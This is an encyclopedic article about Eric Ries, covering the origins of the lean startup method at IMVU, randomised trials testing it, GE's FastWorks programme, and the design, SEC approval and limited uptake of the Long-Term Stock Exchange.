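# Eric Ries: from The Lean Startup to the Long-Term Stock Exchange and the governance of AI companies

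## IMVU and the origin of the lean startup method

Eric Ries (born 1978) is an American entrepreneur and author best known for the lean startup method, a way of building a new product by testing its riskiest assumptions on real customers early and cheaply. He developed it as chief technology officer of IMVU, a California company that runs a chat service built around animated 3D characters. He later took the method into large companies, founded a US stock exchange meant to favour long-term management, and in 2026 published *Incorruptible*, a book about why companies abandon their original purpose. He says he has also advised companies on that problem, including the AI developer Anthropic.

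"Startup" usually means a young company that hopes to grow fast from a new product. Ries defines it by uncertainty instead of age or size, as an institution "designed to create new products and services under conditions of extreme uncertainty", according to Derek Sivers's reading notes on *The Lean Startup*. Few startups can cover their expenses at first, so the founders sell part of the company to investors. Angel investors use their own money, while venture investors use money from a fund and expect a few large successes to cover many losses. Both get their money back if another company buys the startup or if it holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Until then, investors exert much of their influence through the board of directors, a small group that oversees the company on the shareholders' behalf, approves its largest decisions and can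 dismiss the chief executive.

### Catalyst Recruiting and There.com

Ries started his first company, Catalyst Recruiting, at Yale in 1999. Students would post profiles online and employers would pay to see them. He called the company "a big disaster" in a July 2011 interview with Xconomy, *Eric Ries and the Origins of the Lean Startup Theory*. Catalyst folded with the dot-com crash, according to *IMVU*, a Stanford business school teaching case (Coates, 2007).

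In 2001 he joined There.com as a software engineer. Will Harvey, a video game developer, had founded the company in 1998 to build a virtual world where people could meet and do things together. It raised $40 million. According to Coates, managers planned to launch in early 2002 but kept adding features and repeatedly postponed the date, while hiding the product from the public. They held focus groups, but Ries recalled that the marketing team arranged them to get the answers it wanted. There.com opened in October 2003, with coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. It took in $20,000 in its first month, and sales stayed flat for the next six months. Management then turned to simulation software for the military.

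Ries told Xconomy that There.com had about 200 employees at launch and needed a mass audience at once, but attracted almost nobody beyond keen early users. Second Life, a rival virtual world that launched around the same time, did well with early users alone because its business did not depend on the mainstream. In hindsight, Ries attributed both of his failures to starting with the technology instead of working backward from the business result each company wanted. Other causes are easy to find. Catalyst ran into a crash, and There.com required a 100-megabyte download and a powerful computer, which shut out many buyers. Still, There.com did spend five years and $40 million before it learned whether enough people would pay.

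### IMVU

Harvey, Ries and three colleagues started IMVU in 2004, on 1 April by Ries's account and in June by Coates's. They raised $1 million from angel investors. The money had to last 18 months, so they kept spending below $56,000 a month. Five of the team's six members were developers, and the sixth spent all his time collecting customers' opinions.

One of the angel investors was Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who had lost money on There.com. In *Hear how the Lean Startup began*, Blank (2015) recalled that he agreed to invest on the condition that Harvey and Ries take his class at the Haas business school in Berkeley. Ries described this to Xconomy as a suggestion that came with a $50,000 cheque, though he understood that Blank wanted the pair to fix a problem. The class taught what Blank called customer development, which holds that a startup's beliefs about its customers are guesses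 and that founders have to leave the office to find the facts that could correct them. Ries thought this important and "wildly impractical". He and Harvey argued on the drive home and could not agree on what the lecture had taught them. Ries said Blank influenced IMVU more as an adviser and board member than as a teacher.

IMVU began selling its first product in November 2004, five to seven months after its founding, depending on which start date is correct. The product was an unfinished beta that often crashed users' computers, but customers could already buy $25 bundles of credits to spend on clothes and accessories for their characters.

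IMVU's founders had designed the product as an add-on to existing instant-messaging programs because they assumed that nobody would want to switch to a new one. Harvey told Mitra in *Learning From Failures* (2010) that this assumption was wrong. Customers did not mind another program, and they wanted to use their 3D characters to make new friends rather than talk to people already on their contact lists. IMVU dropped the add-on and built a standalone program.

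The team misread customers in smaller ways too. In September 2008, Ries described one case on his blog, Startup Lessons Learned. Users kept asking to "try IMVU by themselves" before they invited friends. The engineers, many of whom came from video games, built a single-player mode, but the data showed that it made little difference. The users had wanted to try the service with a stranger first, to avoid embarrassment in front of a friend.

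The customers also differed from those the founders had expected. There.com's core users had been middle-aged women, but about half of IMVU's were 18 or younger. Coates reported that in an average week 2.7 percent of active adult users became paying customers and no teenagers did, although some sent coins in the post. From November 2004 to April 2005, monthly revenue stayed between $300 and $600. One director looked at the graph and asked whether it was missing a couple of zeros. Another wanted IMVU to withdraw the product, finish it privately and release it again.

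In May 2005 IMVU let users charge credits to a mobile phone bill. Revenue rose to $1,400 that month and $2,200 in June, and the founders concluded that teenagers had lacked only a way to pay. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Ries wrote in 2008 that whenever revenue jumped at IMVU, everyone in the company was convinced that their own project had caused it.

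The small upturn was enough to attract investors, and within a week the founders had seven offers from venture firms and a $20 million bid from a search company. IMVU stayed independent and raised $8 million and then $10 million in venture capital. By August 2010, according to Harvey, its revenue was running at about $40 million a year.

Ries ran engineering at IMVU using a practice now called continuous deployment. An engineer made a small change, and thousands of automated tests checked it, ideally within ten minutes. If it passed, it went straight to customers, though a monitoring system could still reject it if the live service malfunctioned. Most software teams at the time saved up months of changes for one large release. New engineers at IMVU had to release something on their first or second day. The company came to average 50 releases a day, according to the sales page for Ries's collected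 posts, *Startup Lessons Learned*.

Ries argued on Startup Lessons Learned that such speed need not produce bad software. His case rests largely on batch size. When a small release breaks something, the cause lies in the few lines that just changed, so engineers can find and undo it quickly. He also distinguished two kinds of fault. Code that behaves unpredictably slows down all later work, so engineers must fix it at once. A feature that works reliably but does not do what customers expect can wait, since customers may turn out not to want it at all.

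In 2008, after IMVU hired a new chief executive, Ries stepped down as chief technology officer and stayed on as a board observer. That year, according to LSE's *A Conversation with Eric Ries* (2015), he became a venture adviser at Kleiner Perkins, a large Silicon Valley investment firm.

### How the method works

Ries summarizes the method as a loop, "Build, Measure, Learn". In practice, a team plans the steps in reverse. It decides what it most needs to learn, then what to measure to find out, and then the least it can build to get that measurement.

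The first step is to state an assumption the business depends on in a form that measurement can disprove. The 2011 book identifies two assumptions that every startup makes: that customers will find the product valuable, and that there is a workable way for new customers to discover it. IMVU, for instance, aimed to have 4 percent of its registered users pay.

Next the team builds a minimum viable product, the smallest version that can test the assumption. IMVU's beta was small by There.com's standards but still larger than it had to be. Ries writes in the book that he spent months on code to connect IMVU to existing messaging networks, then threw it away. The founders could have learned the same thing from a web page offering the add-on for download before it existed.

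The team then measures what customers do rather than what they say they would do. Ries calls the resulting knowledge about customers validated learning. His preferred tool is the split test, in which the team randomly shows new users either the old version or the changed one and compares how the two groups behave.

Total visitors and sales are a poor measure of progress, because a company that doubles its advertising will probably get about twice the visitors and more sales even if its product is no better. Ries instead proposes innovation accounting, which measures progress by how each new group of customers behaves. IMVU tracked what share of the people who registered in a given period downloaded the software, chatted once, chatted five times, or bought something. A team first measures these percentages with a minimum viable product, then tries to improve them and checks whether they change.

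If they do, the team perseveres. If repeated changes leave them flat, it considers a pivot, a change of strategy that keeps what the tests have taught. Ries contrasted this with starting over with a new idea in *Pivot, don't jump to a new vision* (2009), on Startup Lessons Learned. When IMVU pivoted away from the add-on, it kept its characters and chat technology but gave up a phrase in its mission statement about spending time online with friends. The method sets no threshold for this decision. Ries wrote in 2008 that a team should give up on a single feature only when it has tried everything it can think of and has stopped learning, which leaves much to judgement.

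### Five dollars a day

IMVU's advertising shows the loop at work on a small budget. In the Startup Lessons Learned post *SEM on five dollars a day*, Ries explained that he bought clicks from Google at five cents each and capped the budget at $5 a day, which brought 100 new people to the website daily. At first none of them bought anything. The team adjusted the payment system, then the path that led to it, and kept working backwards until it found that nobody was getting past the first page. It fixed or removed one step after another until the visitors brought in more than $5 a day, then spent the surplus on more clicks. If the new visitors were less interested and conversion rates fell, the team stopped raising the budget and went back to working on the product.

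At Blank's suggestion, IMVU also used the clicks to learn which other products had customers like its own. It placed advertisements on searches for every related product it could think of, followed by the word "chat", and compared how the visitors from each search behaved. Each visitor cost a few cents.

Accounts differ on how well this worked. Ries remembered no sales at first, while Harvey remembered that about one visitor in 100 paid from the start. Coates put the rate at 0.4 percent of people who registered. Harvey's figure looks too high for the early months. At $25 per buyer, it would have brought in about $750 a month, more than IMVU took in during any month before May 2005.

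In September 2008, Ries published a sample report for comparing product versions. He invented the figures, but IMVU used reports of this kind. Each percentage is a share of the people who registered.

| Version | People registered | Downloaded | Chatted | Purchased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing version | 1,000 | 65% | 35% | 10% |
| Redesign A | 1,000 | 75% | 35% | 10% |
| Redesign B | 500 | 40% | 20% | 5% |

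Redesign B does worse at every stage. Redesign A persuades more people to download, but no more of them go on to chat or buy. A team that counted only downloads would declare it a success. Ries thinks the redesign has lost something good in the old version and needs more work.

A startup with few visitors needs a long time to measure rare events. By the usual statistical conventions, a test needs about 2,300 visitors per version to distinguish a purchase rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. With 100 visitors a day split between two versions, that takes more than six weeks. Detecting the jump in downloads from 65 to 75 percent would take about 330 registrations per version. A startup as small as IMVU could therefore test the early steps quickly but had to wait much longer for results on purchases.

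### What Ries borrowed and what he added

Ries took from Blank the principle that founders must leave the building to find out who their customers are. But Blank's scheme had little to do with how engineers worked. Ries told Xconomy that it let a company change its product only at fixed milestones, while the engineers carried on like a train on rails. He took the other half of his method from agile development, a family of methods in which programmers deliver working software in short cycles. Agile teams moved fast, but they took their instructions from the business side and did not ask whether anyone wanted the result. Ries combined the two approaches so that the company also learned something about its customers from each piece of engineering work.

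Ries began to read about lean manufacturing, the approach that Toyota pioneered, only in his last years at IMVU, when most of the company's practices were already in place. It gave him an explanation of why they worked, which he badly wanted because he had to defend them to every new employee and investor. It also gave him the terms "small batches", "elimination of waste" and "five whys". The last is a routine of asking why a fault occurred, then why that cause arose, and so on until the team reaches something it can fix permanently.

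Ries changed the definition of waste, one of the central ideas of lean manufacturing, to suit startups. A lean factory counts any activity that creates no value for the customer as waste. In *Lean startups vs lean companies*, an October 2008 post on Startup Lessons Learned, Ries conceded that most experiments are waste by that standard. He proposed that a startup should instead define waste as anything that does not help it learn about customers. An ugly prototype is then worth building if it settles a question, unlike a polished feature that nobody has tested. He credited Blank with the underlying distinction between a startup and an established company.

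Measurement was the other addition. IMVU's engineers produced new features so fast that they could impress the board even when sales were flat. Ries told Xconomy that the founders would have said they agreed with Blank's advice but never followed it if monthly numbers hadn't made them feel they were failing.

### From a blog to a book

Ries first proposed the name "lean startup" in 2008, at a meeting with Blank and the investor Mike Maples. In 2011 he recalled that this was "years after I'd left the company", which conflicts with his leaving IMVU in 2008. On 8 September 2008 he used the name on his blog in two senses, to mean that a startup spends little and that it applies lean thinking to developing new products. He argued that free software, agile development and rapid work with customers had made such startups possible.

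Ries had started the blog anonymously. He told Xconomy that he did not want people to listen because of his title at Kleiner Perkins, and that he wanted to be able to walk away if they thought it was stupid. Ten days after the post on the lean startup, he had five subscribers, and when he asked who they were, they wanted to know who he was. In the spring of 2009 he spoke on a side stage at the Web 2.0 Expo, a technology conference, and the organisers did not film his talk, according to Xconomy's *Eric Ries, the Face of the Lean Startup Movement*. A year later he was entrepreneur-in-residence at Harvard Business School.

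*The Lean Startup* (Ries, 2011) brought the method together for general readers and briefly proposed a new kind of stock exchange. The book came out on 13 September 2011 and entered the *New York Times* advice bestseller list at number two. Its publisher has since reported sales of more than a million copies. Sivers, whose own book it replaced at the top of Amazon's entrepreneurship chart, said he recommended the methodology more than any other but gave the book six out of ten.

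Much of the case for the method rested on IMVU, a single company whose history Ries told himself. In September 2008, before he had much of an audience, he acknowledged that the people who had made IMVU's odd decisions still argued over whether those decisions or some outside factor explained the company's success. He wrote that Stanford students who studied IMVU, by contrast, tended to agree that the decisions had been right.

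## Tests of the method and its use in large companies

IMVU's history could not show whether the lean startup method worked, because nobody could know how the company would have done without it. Researchers have since studied hundreds of startups at once, sometimes in randomised trials, but each study covers only one part of the method, such as a way of reasoning, a software tool or a short course.

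### Teaching founders to reason like scientists

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial, which took place in Milan in 2016. All 116 Italian startups in the trial received ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. Founders in a randomly selected group also learned to work as scientists do, by stating a theory of why their business should succeed, deriving hypotheses from it, testing them and acting on the results. Over about a year, they earned more revenue than the other founders and more often made radical pivots, meaning major changes to what they offered or to whom.

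With so few firms, chance could have produced some of this. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Milan, Turin and London, and *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (2024) pools all four trials, for a total of 759 firms. Every instructor taught both groups, at different times. Both groups learned to use interviews, surveys, split tests and the business model canvas, a one-page chart with nine boxes for things like customers, costs and revenue. Only the treatment group had to explain why the contents of the boxes should fit together and create value, and then test that explanation.

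One London participant, who sold consumer electronics, theorised that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted a particular problem solved. He therefore began advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices. These cards sold much better than the ones he still advertised as products, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

The table shows how the founders who learned the scientific approach differed from those who did not.

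| Trial | Firms | Probability of ending the project | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The training's clearest effect was to make firms more likely to end their projects, and to do so nearly three weeks sooner. About a third of all the firms ended their projects during the study. Camuffo and colleagues count the effect as a benefit, since founders who drop a bad idea can put their time into a better one, but they could not observe how the abandoned projects would have done.

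The original result on pivots did not hold in the pooled data, where the training had no clear effect on the number of pivots. It did raise the chance of pivoting exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lower the chance of pivoting more than twice by 3.7 points. The researchers suggest that founders with a theory can rank their options in advance and try the best ones first, and that their greater doubt leads them to give up sooner when those fail.

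The revenue result is weaker. Many firms earned nothing during the study and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few companies have a large influence on the average. The difference is statistically significant in the pooled data, but only the Turin trial shows a significant difference on its own.

These trials also cannot show whether founders who experiment do better than founders who don't, which is the comparison that matters most for Ries. According to the registry entry published by the Innovation Growth Lab, about 80 percent of the training was the same for both groups, including the value of experimentation and the possibility of pivoting. The control group therefore learned much of what *The Lean Startup* teaches, and the trials measure only what founders gain from adding an explicit theory and more disciplined tests.

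*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in Tanzania that randomly assigned 151 agribusiness entrepreneurs to lean startup training or a rival course, each with six half-day sessions. Both courses covered experiments, but the rival course asked entrepreneurs to work out a theory of cause and effect before running any.

The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary entrepreneur who wants to sell bottled gas to city households that cook with charcoal. On the lean course, she would test her assumptions one at a time, such as whether households know that charcoal harms their health and whether families want something different from single people. On the other course, she would first set out how these factors depend on one another, then test those connections.

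The two groups abandoned projects at similar rates, but by the end of the 15-month study the theory group had higher revenue and profits on average. Its members also made more coordinated changes, altering the central idea of the business and its day-to-day operations together. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this may explain the better results. Camuffo and Gambardella took part in both this trial and the pooled study, and Gambardella co-wrote the main theoretical criticism of lean startup. A replication by an unconnected team would therefore be especially valuable.

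### Split tests and short courses

*Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) tracked the use of split tests, also known as A/B tests, at 35,918 technology startups from April 2015 to July 2018. The researchers used one database to detect when each company installed A/B testing software and another to estimate its weekly page views. Only about one company in six used such software at any point.

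Companies with the software had 280 percent more page views than companies without it, mostly because stronger companies were more likely to install it. When the researchers compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference shrank to 46 percent. It fell to about 12 percent once they allowed for other software the company had adopted, and to 8.5 percent once they also allowed for how fast the company was already growing. *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, the version published by Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022), reports a much larger improvement of 30 to 100 percent after a year of use. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it is positive in both versions.

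The 2019 version also found that companies that adopted the software became more likely both to exceed 100,000 page views in a week and to have none. The gains went mainly to companies more than about five years old. The youngest, at around two years, seemed to do slightly worse with the software, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. This is awkward for a method aimed at new companies, but it is consistent with the fact that split tests need more visitors than most new companies have.

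The researchers did not decide which companies got the software, so a new manager or a change of strategy could have caused both the testing and the growth. They also measured traffic instead of profit, and they knew which companies had installed the software but not how they used it.

A trial in the United States comes closer to testing entrepreneurship training as a whole. *Learning to Quit?* (Bailey, Fehder and colleagues, 2026) studied 553 science and technology startups in 12 shared office spaces. Startups that received a short, intensive course were more likely to shut down, and did so sooner. Those that survived raised more outside money and had more employees and higher revenue than surviving startups in the control group. The trial did not specifically test Ries's method. A 2024 draft of the paper compares the course to those run by business schools and accelerators, which are programmes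 that coach groups of young companies for a few months.

The comparison of surviving companies can mislead, because a course that persuades founders with weak companies to quit will make the rest look better on average even if it improves none of them. The finding on closures does not have this problem, and it agrees with the result from Italy and London. Across these studies, the best-supported benefit of a more experimental approach is that founders give up sooner on ideas they come to doubt.

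### Can customers judge a new idea?

The main theoretical objection is that quick customer tests steer founders towards ideas that are easy to test. Felin, Gambardella and colleagues (2019) argue in *Lean startup and the business model* that customers can react usefully to a small improvement to a familiar product, but have trouble judging a product unlike anything they have seen. Founders who rely on customers' reactions will therefore tend to find value where it is easy to observe and end up with incremental products. Felin and colleagues trace part of the problem to the method's roots in lean manufacturing, which aimed to improve existing processes rather than to invent new kinds of product.

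They also object that the method gives founders little help in forming a hypothesis. Blank and a co-author had called a hypothesis "just a fancy word for guess". The critics argue that a good hypothesis follows from a theory about something other people have missed, and that the founder can use this theory to judge which evidence matters. Without it, a founder who hears ten customers ask for ten different features cannot tell whom to believe. In *A Scientific Method for Startups* (2024), Felin and colleagues add that the most useful early test may not involve customers. If a product depends on an unsolved technical problem, the founder might do better to work on that first.

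In *Lean Startup and the business model* (2020), Bocken and Snihur reply that the critics fault the method for not doing something it was never meant to do. They say the method starts once a founder has a vision, which can be as radical as the founder likes. Ries had described it similarly in *Hypothesis-Driven Entrepreneurship* (2012), where he and two Harvard colleagues wrote that founders translate a vision into hypotheses that tests could prove false.

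The defenders also think conviction is the greater danger. They say Webvan, an online grocer that failed after the dot-com boom, and Better Place, an electric-car company that went bankrupt in the 2010s, committed to bold theories before testing them. Experiments can also lead to something more novel than the original plan. PayPal began with software that gave executives secure access to company systems from handheld organisers, and succeeded only after it switched to sending money by email. Bocken and Snihur concede that some ideas need expensive research before anyone can test them.

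Examples chosen after the fact can support either side. IMVU's founders, for example, had a sensible theory behind their add-on, but customers proved it wrong. Both sides agree, however, that the method does not supply the initial idea, and the Tanzanian results suggest that this gap matters. Founders seem to benefit from thinking more before the first test than the lean course asked them to.

### From startups to large companies

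Ries defines a startup by the uncertainty it faces, so a team inside a large corporation can be one too. He set out how to manage such teams in *The Leader's Guide* (2015), which he sold through a Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign that raised $588,903. He treated the book as a minimum viable product for a fuller one, *The Startup Way* (2017).

*The Startup Way* argues that large companies manage new products with tools designed for established ones. A manager typically wins a yearly budget by forecasting sales that nobody can yet know, and then has good reason to hide bad news. Ries proposes instead that the company give each new idea to a small team from different departments, whose members work on nothing else. The team gets a fixed sum to spend as it sees fit, and receives more only when it can show what it has learned about customers. Ries calls this metered funding.

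The team reports to a growth board, a small group of executives who fill the role of an independent startup's investors and directors. At each meeting the board looks at the evidence and decides whether the team should continue, pivot or stop. This relies on the same willingness to quit that trained founders showed in the trials. But those trials involved mostly very small firms, and an executive who stops a colleague's project faces pressures that a founder does not.

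The main example in the book is General Electric (GE), which at the time made jet engines, power turbines, medical scanners and household appliances. Ries began advising the company in 2012. One of his first cases was an engine that GE planned to develop over five years for several markets. He pressed the team to say what it could sell sooner to test demand, and the team decided to modify an existing engine for a single use.

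GE turned this approach into a company-wide programme called FastWorks. Brad Power reported in *Harvard Business Review* that by 2014 GE had introduced nearly 1,000 executives to the method and started more than 100 projects. One team developed a refrigerator by showing successive versions to customers and designers. GE said the project cost half as much and took half as long as usual, and that the refrigerator sold at more than twice the normal rate. These are GE's own figures for a project it chose to publicise, and the project had no comparison group.

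GE's share price fell by more than 40 percent in 2017, and the company halved its dividend that November. In January 2018 it announced a $6.2 billion charge to cover losses on old insurance policies. Adam Lashinsky examined GE's decline in *Fortune* the following month.

Most of the damage came from decisions that FastWorks did not govern. GE had sold the insurance long before it met Ries, and it bought the power business of the French company Alstom in 2015, shortly before demand for large gas turbines fell. A better process for developing products such as refrigerators could not have made up for either. The decline is therefore poor evidence that the method fails to improve individual products. But it does count against the broader claim that FastWorks transformed GE, because GE made its largest bets without the staged funding and early tests that Ries recommended for new products.

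### AI products as experiments

In 2026 Ries argued that successful AI products, including OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, began as small experiments. Both products' histories partly support this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview" to see how people would use it. Claude Code started as an internal prototype that Anthropic's own engineers used before the company offered it to customers.

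Each product, however, put a simple interface on a language model that had taken years of expensive research and a great deal of computing power to develop. The companies had paid for that work largely because they believed that bigger models trained on more data would become more capable, which no early customer could have confirmed. Ries's account fits the products well, but the models behind them look more like the theory-led bets that Felin and colleagues describe.

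## The Long-Term Stock Exchange: design, approval and record

Research that takes years to become profitable needs patient shareholders, and Ries thought the US stock market discouraged patience. Listed companies there must publish results every three months, and many investors buy and sell quickly in response. A manager who cuts $10 million of research spending raises that quarter's profit by about the same amount, while any product the research might have led to was years away. If their pay and job depend on the share price, the cut can be rational for them even when it harms the company.

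At the end of *The Lean Startup*, Ries sketched an exchange to change these incentives. Listed companies would report on their new products through innovation accounting and tie executives' pay to long-term performance. Higher trading costs would discourage rapid buying and selling. From 2015 he organised a company to build the exchange, called the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE). The company raised about $19 million from some 70 investors, including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Greylock Partners.

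The company also blamed short-term pressure for a fall in the number of businesses willing to go public. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reported that the number of initial public offerings dropped by about 77 percent between 1997 and 2017 (SEC, 2018). But the studies they cited attributed the decline instead to the cost of being a public company, the advantages of selling to a larger firm and the growth of private funding.

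An exchange has limited power over the traders Ries worried about. It matches buyers with sellers, and it lists companies, which pay it fees and agree to follow its listing standards. But US shares can trade on any exchange, whichever one lists them, as McCrank (2018) explained in *IEX drops proposal for startup LTSE to run listings on its exchange*. If LTSE had made trading expensive, traders could have bought and sold the same shares elsewhere, so its listing standards were its main way to influence companies and their shareholders.

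### The proposal with IEX

Registering a new exchange takes time, so LTSE first tried to offer its standards through an existing one, IEX, which had opened in 2016 and wanted to compete for listings with the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq. LTSE wrote the rules and planned to register its own exchange later, according to IEX's notice in the Federal Register (2018). IEX filed the proposal with the SEC on 15 March 2018.

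The rules barred a company from paying executives bonuses for results measured over less than a year, and required executives' share awards to vest, or become theirs to keep, over at least five years. A company could make an exception for business necessity if it explained the need. It could forecast its earnings no more than once a year, and a special board committee had to oversee its plans for long-term growth. It also had to report how its research spending was divided between the short term and the long term.

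Another rule dealt with share buybacks, which can make a company look more successful than it is. A company that earns $100 million and has 100 million shares earns $1 per share. If it buys back ten million of them, the same profit comes to $1.11 per share. Under the proposal, the company would also have published its earnings per share with the repurchased shares included, which would still be $1.

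The SEC received 23 letters about the proposal, all broadly in favour. Supporters included CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. At least seven letters came from people who had invested in LTSE or whose firms had, including Marc Andreessen and Reid Hoffman. The letters are therefore weak evidence of demand from companies and investors with no stake in the project.

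### Tenure voting

The most unusual rule was tenure voting, which gives a share more votes the longer its owner has held it. Every share listed under the rules would start with the same number of votes. For each full month after the listing that the owner kept the share registered in their own name, its votes would grow by at least a twelfth of the starting number, up to ten times the starting number. At the minimum rate, a share that began with one vote would have two after a year and ten after nine years. If the owner sold it or moved it out of their own name, it would go back to one vote.

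Registration matters because most investors hold shares in "street name", meaning the company's records show a nominee instead of the investor. Shares held this way would gain no votes. An investment fund could avoid the problem by having its custodian bank register the shares in a way that named the fund.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 million shares. Its founders own 20 million and register them at once. A pension fund owns another 20 million, and the remaining 60 million change hands too often to gain votes. The table shows each group's share of the total vote.

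| Owner | At listing | After two years | After nine years | After nine years, if the fund does not register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders (20 million shares) | 20% | 33% | 43% | 71% |
| Pension fund (20 million) | 20% | 33% | 43% | 7% |
| Other investors (60 million) | 60% | 33% | 13% | 21% |

The case for the scheme is that shareholders who will live with the results of a decision should have more influence over it. If the pension fund registers, it gains votes as fast as the founders do, and together they can outvote investors who may be gone next month. IEX contrasted this with the dual-class structure common among technology companies, in which founders hold a separate class of shares with extra votes. Under tenure voting, any owner of the listed shares could earn extra votes by keeping them, and the founders would get no credit for the years before the listing.

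The objection is that the scheme can entrench insiders. Founders are among the shareholders most likely to stay for nine years, and they know about the registration rule from the start. In the last column, the fund has held its shares for as long as the founders have, but the founders control the company with a fifth of its shares. The proposal also allowed a company to keep a separate class of shares with more votes, so founders could have had both advantages.

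Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares, told the SEC that unequal voting rights are generally bad for ordinary shareholders, though some might prefer this version to the alternatives. The effect is hard to predict because it depends on how many outside investors register and stay, as the table shows. The SEC's staff acknowledged that no data existed on how shares with such rights would behave.

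### What the SEC approved

SEC staff approved the IEX proposal on 29 June 2018, using authority delegated by the commissioners. The same day, the commission suspended the approval to review the decision itself. IEX withdrew the proposal on 15 August, before the review had finished, and the commission formally cancelled the staff's approval in its *Order Setting Aside the Order by Delegated Authority Approving SR-IEX-2018-06* (2020). Ries told McCrank that the plan had always been to build an exchange.

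LTSE applied on 9 November 2018 to become a national securities exchange, a stock market registered with the SEC. The SEC approved the application on 10 May 2019, which put LTSE on course to become the country's 14th such exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Startup Gets Approval to Form New Stock Exchange* (2019).

The approved rules left out almost all of the earlier design. The listing standards were "virtually identical" to IEX's ordinary ones, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Long Term Stock Exchange, Inc* (2019). The Council of Institutional Investors, an association that favours one vote per share, had complained that LTSE reportedly planned to add tenure voting but had left it out of the application. The commission answered that "no such rights are proposed" and that LTSE would have to file separately to add them.

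LTSE's approved rules did not require companies to adopt tenure voting, although some press reports from 2019 suggest that they would have to. The IEX proposal, which never took effect, would have made it compulsory. Companies that were already public would also have found tenure voting hard to add. The voting rules of the major US exchanges, which LTSE's resemble, generally bar listed companies from adopting it because it could reduce existing shareholders' voting power.

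### Rule 14.425

On 25 June 2019, LTSE proposed the rule that distinguishes it from other exchanges. Rule 14.425 requires each listed company to publish five policies:

- The stakeholder policy names the groups the company considers critical to its success. It also covers the company's effect on the environment and its community, its approach to diversity, and how it invests in and rewards employees.
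- The strategy policy defines what the company means by "long-term" and explains how its plans and measures of success fit that period.
- The compensation policy explains how the pay of executives and directors relates to long-term success.
- The board policy explains the directors' part in long-term strategy, including whether the board or one of its committees is responsible for it.
- The investor policy explains how the company deals with its long-term investors.

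The policies must be consistent with five broad principles, such as measuring success in years and decades. The company must review its policies every year and publish them free on its website. The SEC approved the rule on 21 August 2019.

The rule requires companies to publish the policies but leaves most of the content to them. LTSE enforces it by checking that each policy covers the required points, is consistent with the principles and is publicly available, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2019). The rule sets no minimum length for the long term and no limit on short-term bonuses. In its *Notice of Filing*, published in the Federal Register, LTSE acknowledged that SEC rules already required companies to disclose much of what the compensation policy would contain.

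The table compares the rule with the proposal that IEX withdrew.

| Subject | IEX proposal, 2018 | Rule 14.425, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Tenure voting compulsory | No requirement |
| Executive pay | No bonuses for results over less than a year; share awards vest over at least five years | Explain how pay relates to long-term success |
| Earnings forecasts | At most once a year | No limit |
| Board | Separate committee for long-term strategy | Explain who oversees long-term strategy, if anyone |
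| Research spending | Report short-term and long-term amounts | No requirement |

The Council of Institutional Investors, which had opposed LTSE's registration, called the new policies "thoughtful, well-structured". Its change of view is understandable, since Rule 14.425 gives investors more information and takes no votes away from them. But the rule does much less to change the incentives Ries had identified, because a company can comply by describing what it already does. LTSE said in 2019 that it intended to propose further requirements.

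### Companies and trading

LTSE opened for trading in September 2020. On its first day, investors traded 283,765 shares on the exchange, or about three of every 100,000 shares traded in the US market, where daily volume was then roughly ten billion. LTSE was still trying to attract trading firms in April 2026, when it told the SEC (2026) that it would offer new members fee discounts for up to 12 months.

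The first companies to join, in August 2021, were Asana, which makes software for managing work, and Twilio, which sells communications tools to software developers. Both kept their listings on the NYSE. In the Long-Term Stock Exchange's announcement, Twilio's chief executive said that joining would connect the company with investors and peers who shared its values.

Ries described these dual listings as a way to build confidence, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021). LTSE would next seek companies that wanted to list both there and on another exchange at their IPO, and only then try to become a company's main exchange.

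The exchange has made little progress along this path. ThredUp, an online seller of second-hand clothes, joined in 2023. The exchange's website now shows three listed companies: Asana, ThredUp and Bladex, a bank that finances trade in Latin America. Twilio is not among them. All three were already public when they joined.

Ries was still LTSE's chief executive when Asana and Twilio listed. William Harts has run the exchange since 2024. An affiliated company, LTSE Services, sells software to startups and had about 20,000 users in 2019, so the group has had far more success with private companies than with public ones. The group raised $100 million in 2022 from James Walton, a grandson of Walmart's founder, so a lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

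### Why so few companies joined

Growing hostility after 2021 to companies with long-term or social aims cannot explain LTSE's slow start. The exchange opened during a pandemic, but 2021 was the busiest year for US IPOs in two decades, and LTSE gained only two companies that year, both already public. The IPO market shrank sharply in 2022.

New exchanges also struggle to attract listings whatever their rules. IEX had none of the special standards that might put companies off LTSE. But when it withdrew the joint proposal in August 2018, it had not yet won a single company from the NYSE or Nasdaq, which together held nearly the whole market.

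A simpler explanation is that companies gain little by joining. A company can publish five long-term policies on its own website without listing anywhere new. If it joins, its shares still trade on every other exchange, and short-term investors can still buy them. LTSE can remove a company that breaks its rules, but this is a mild penalty for one that keeps its NYSE listing.

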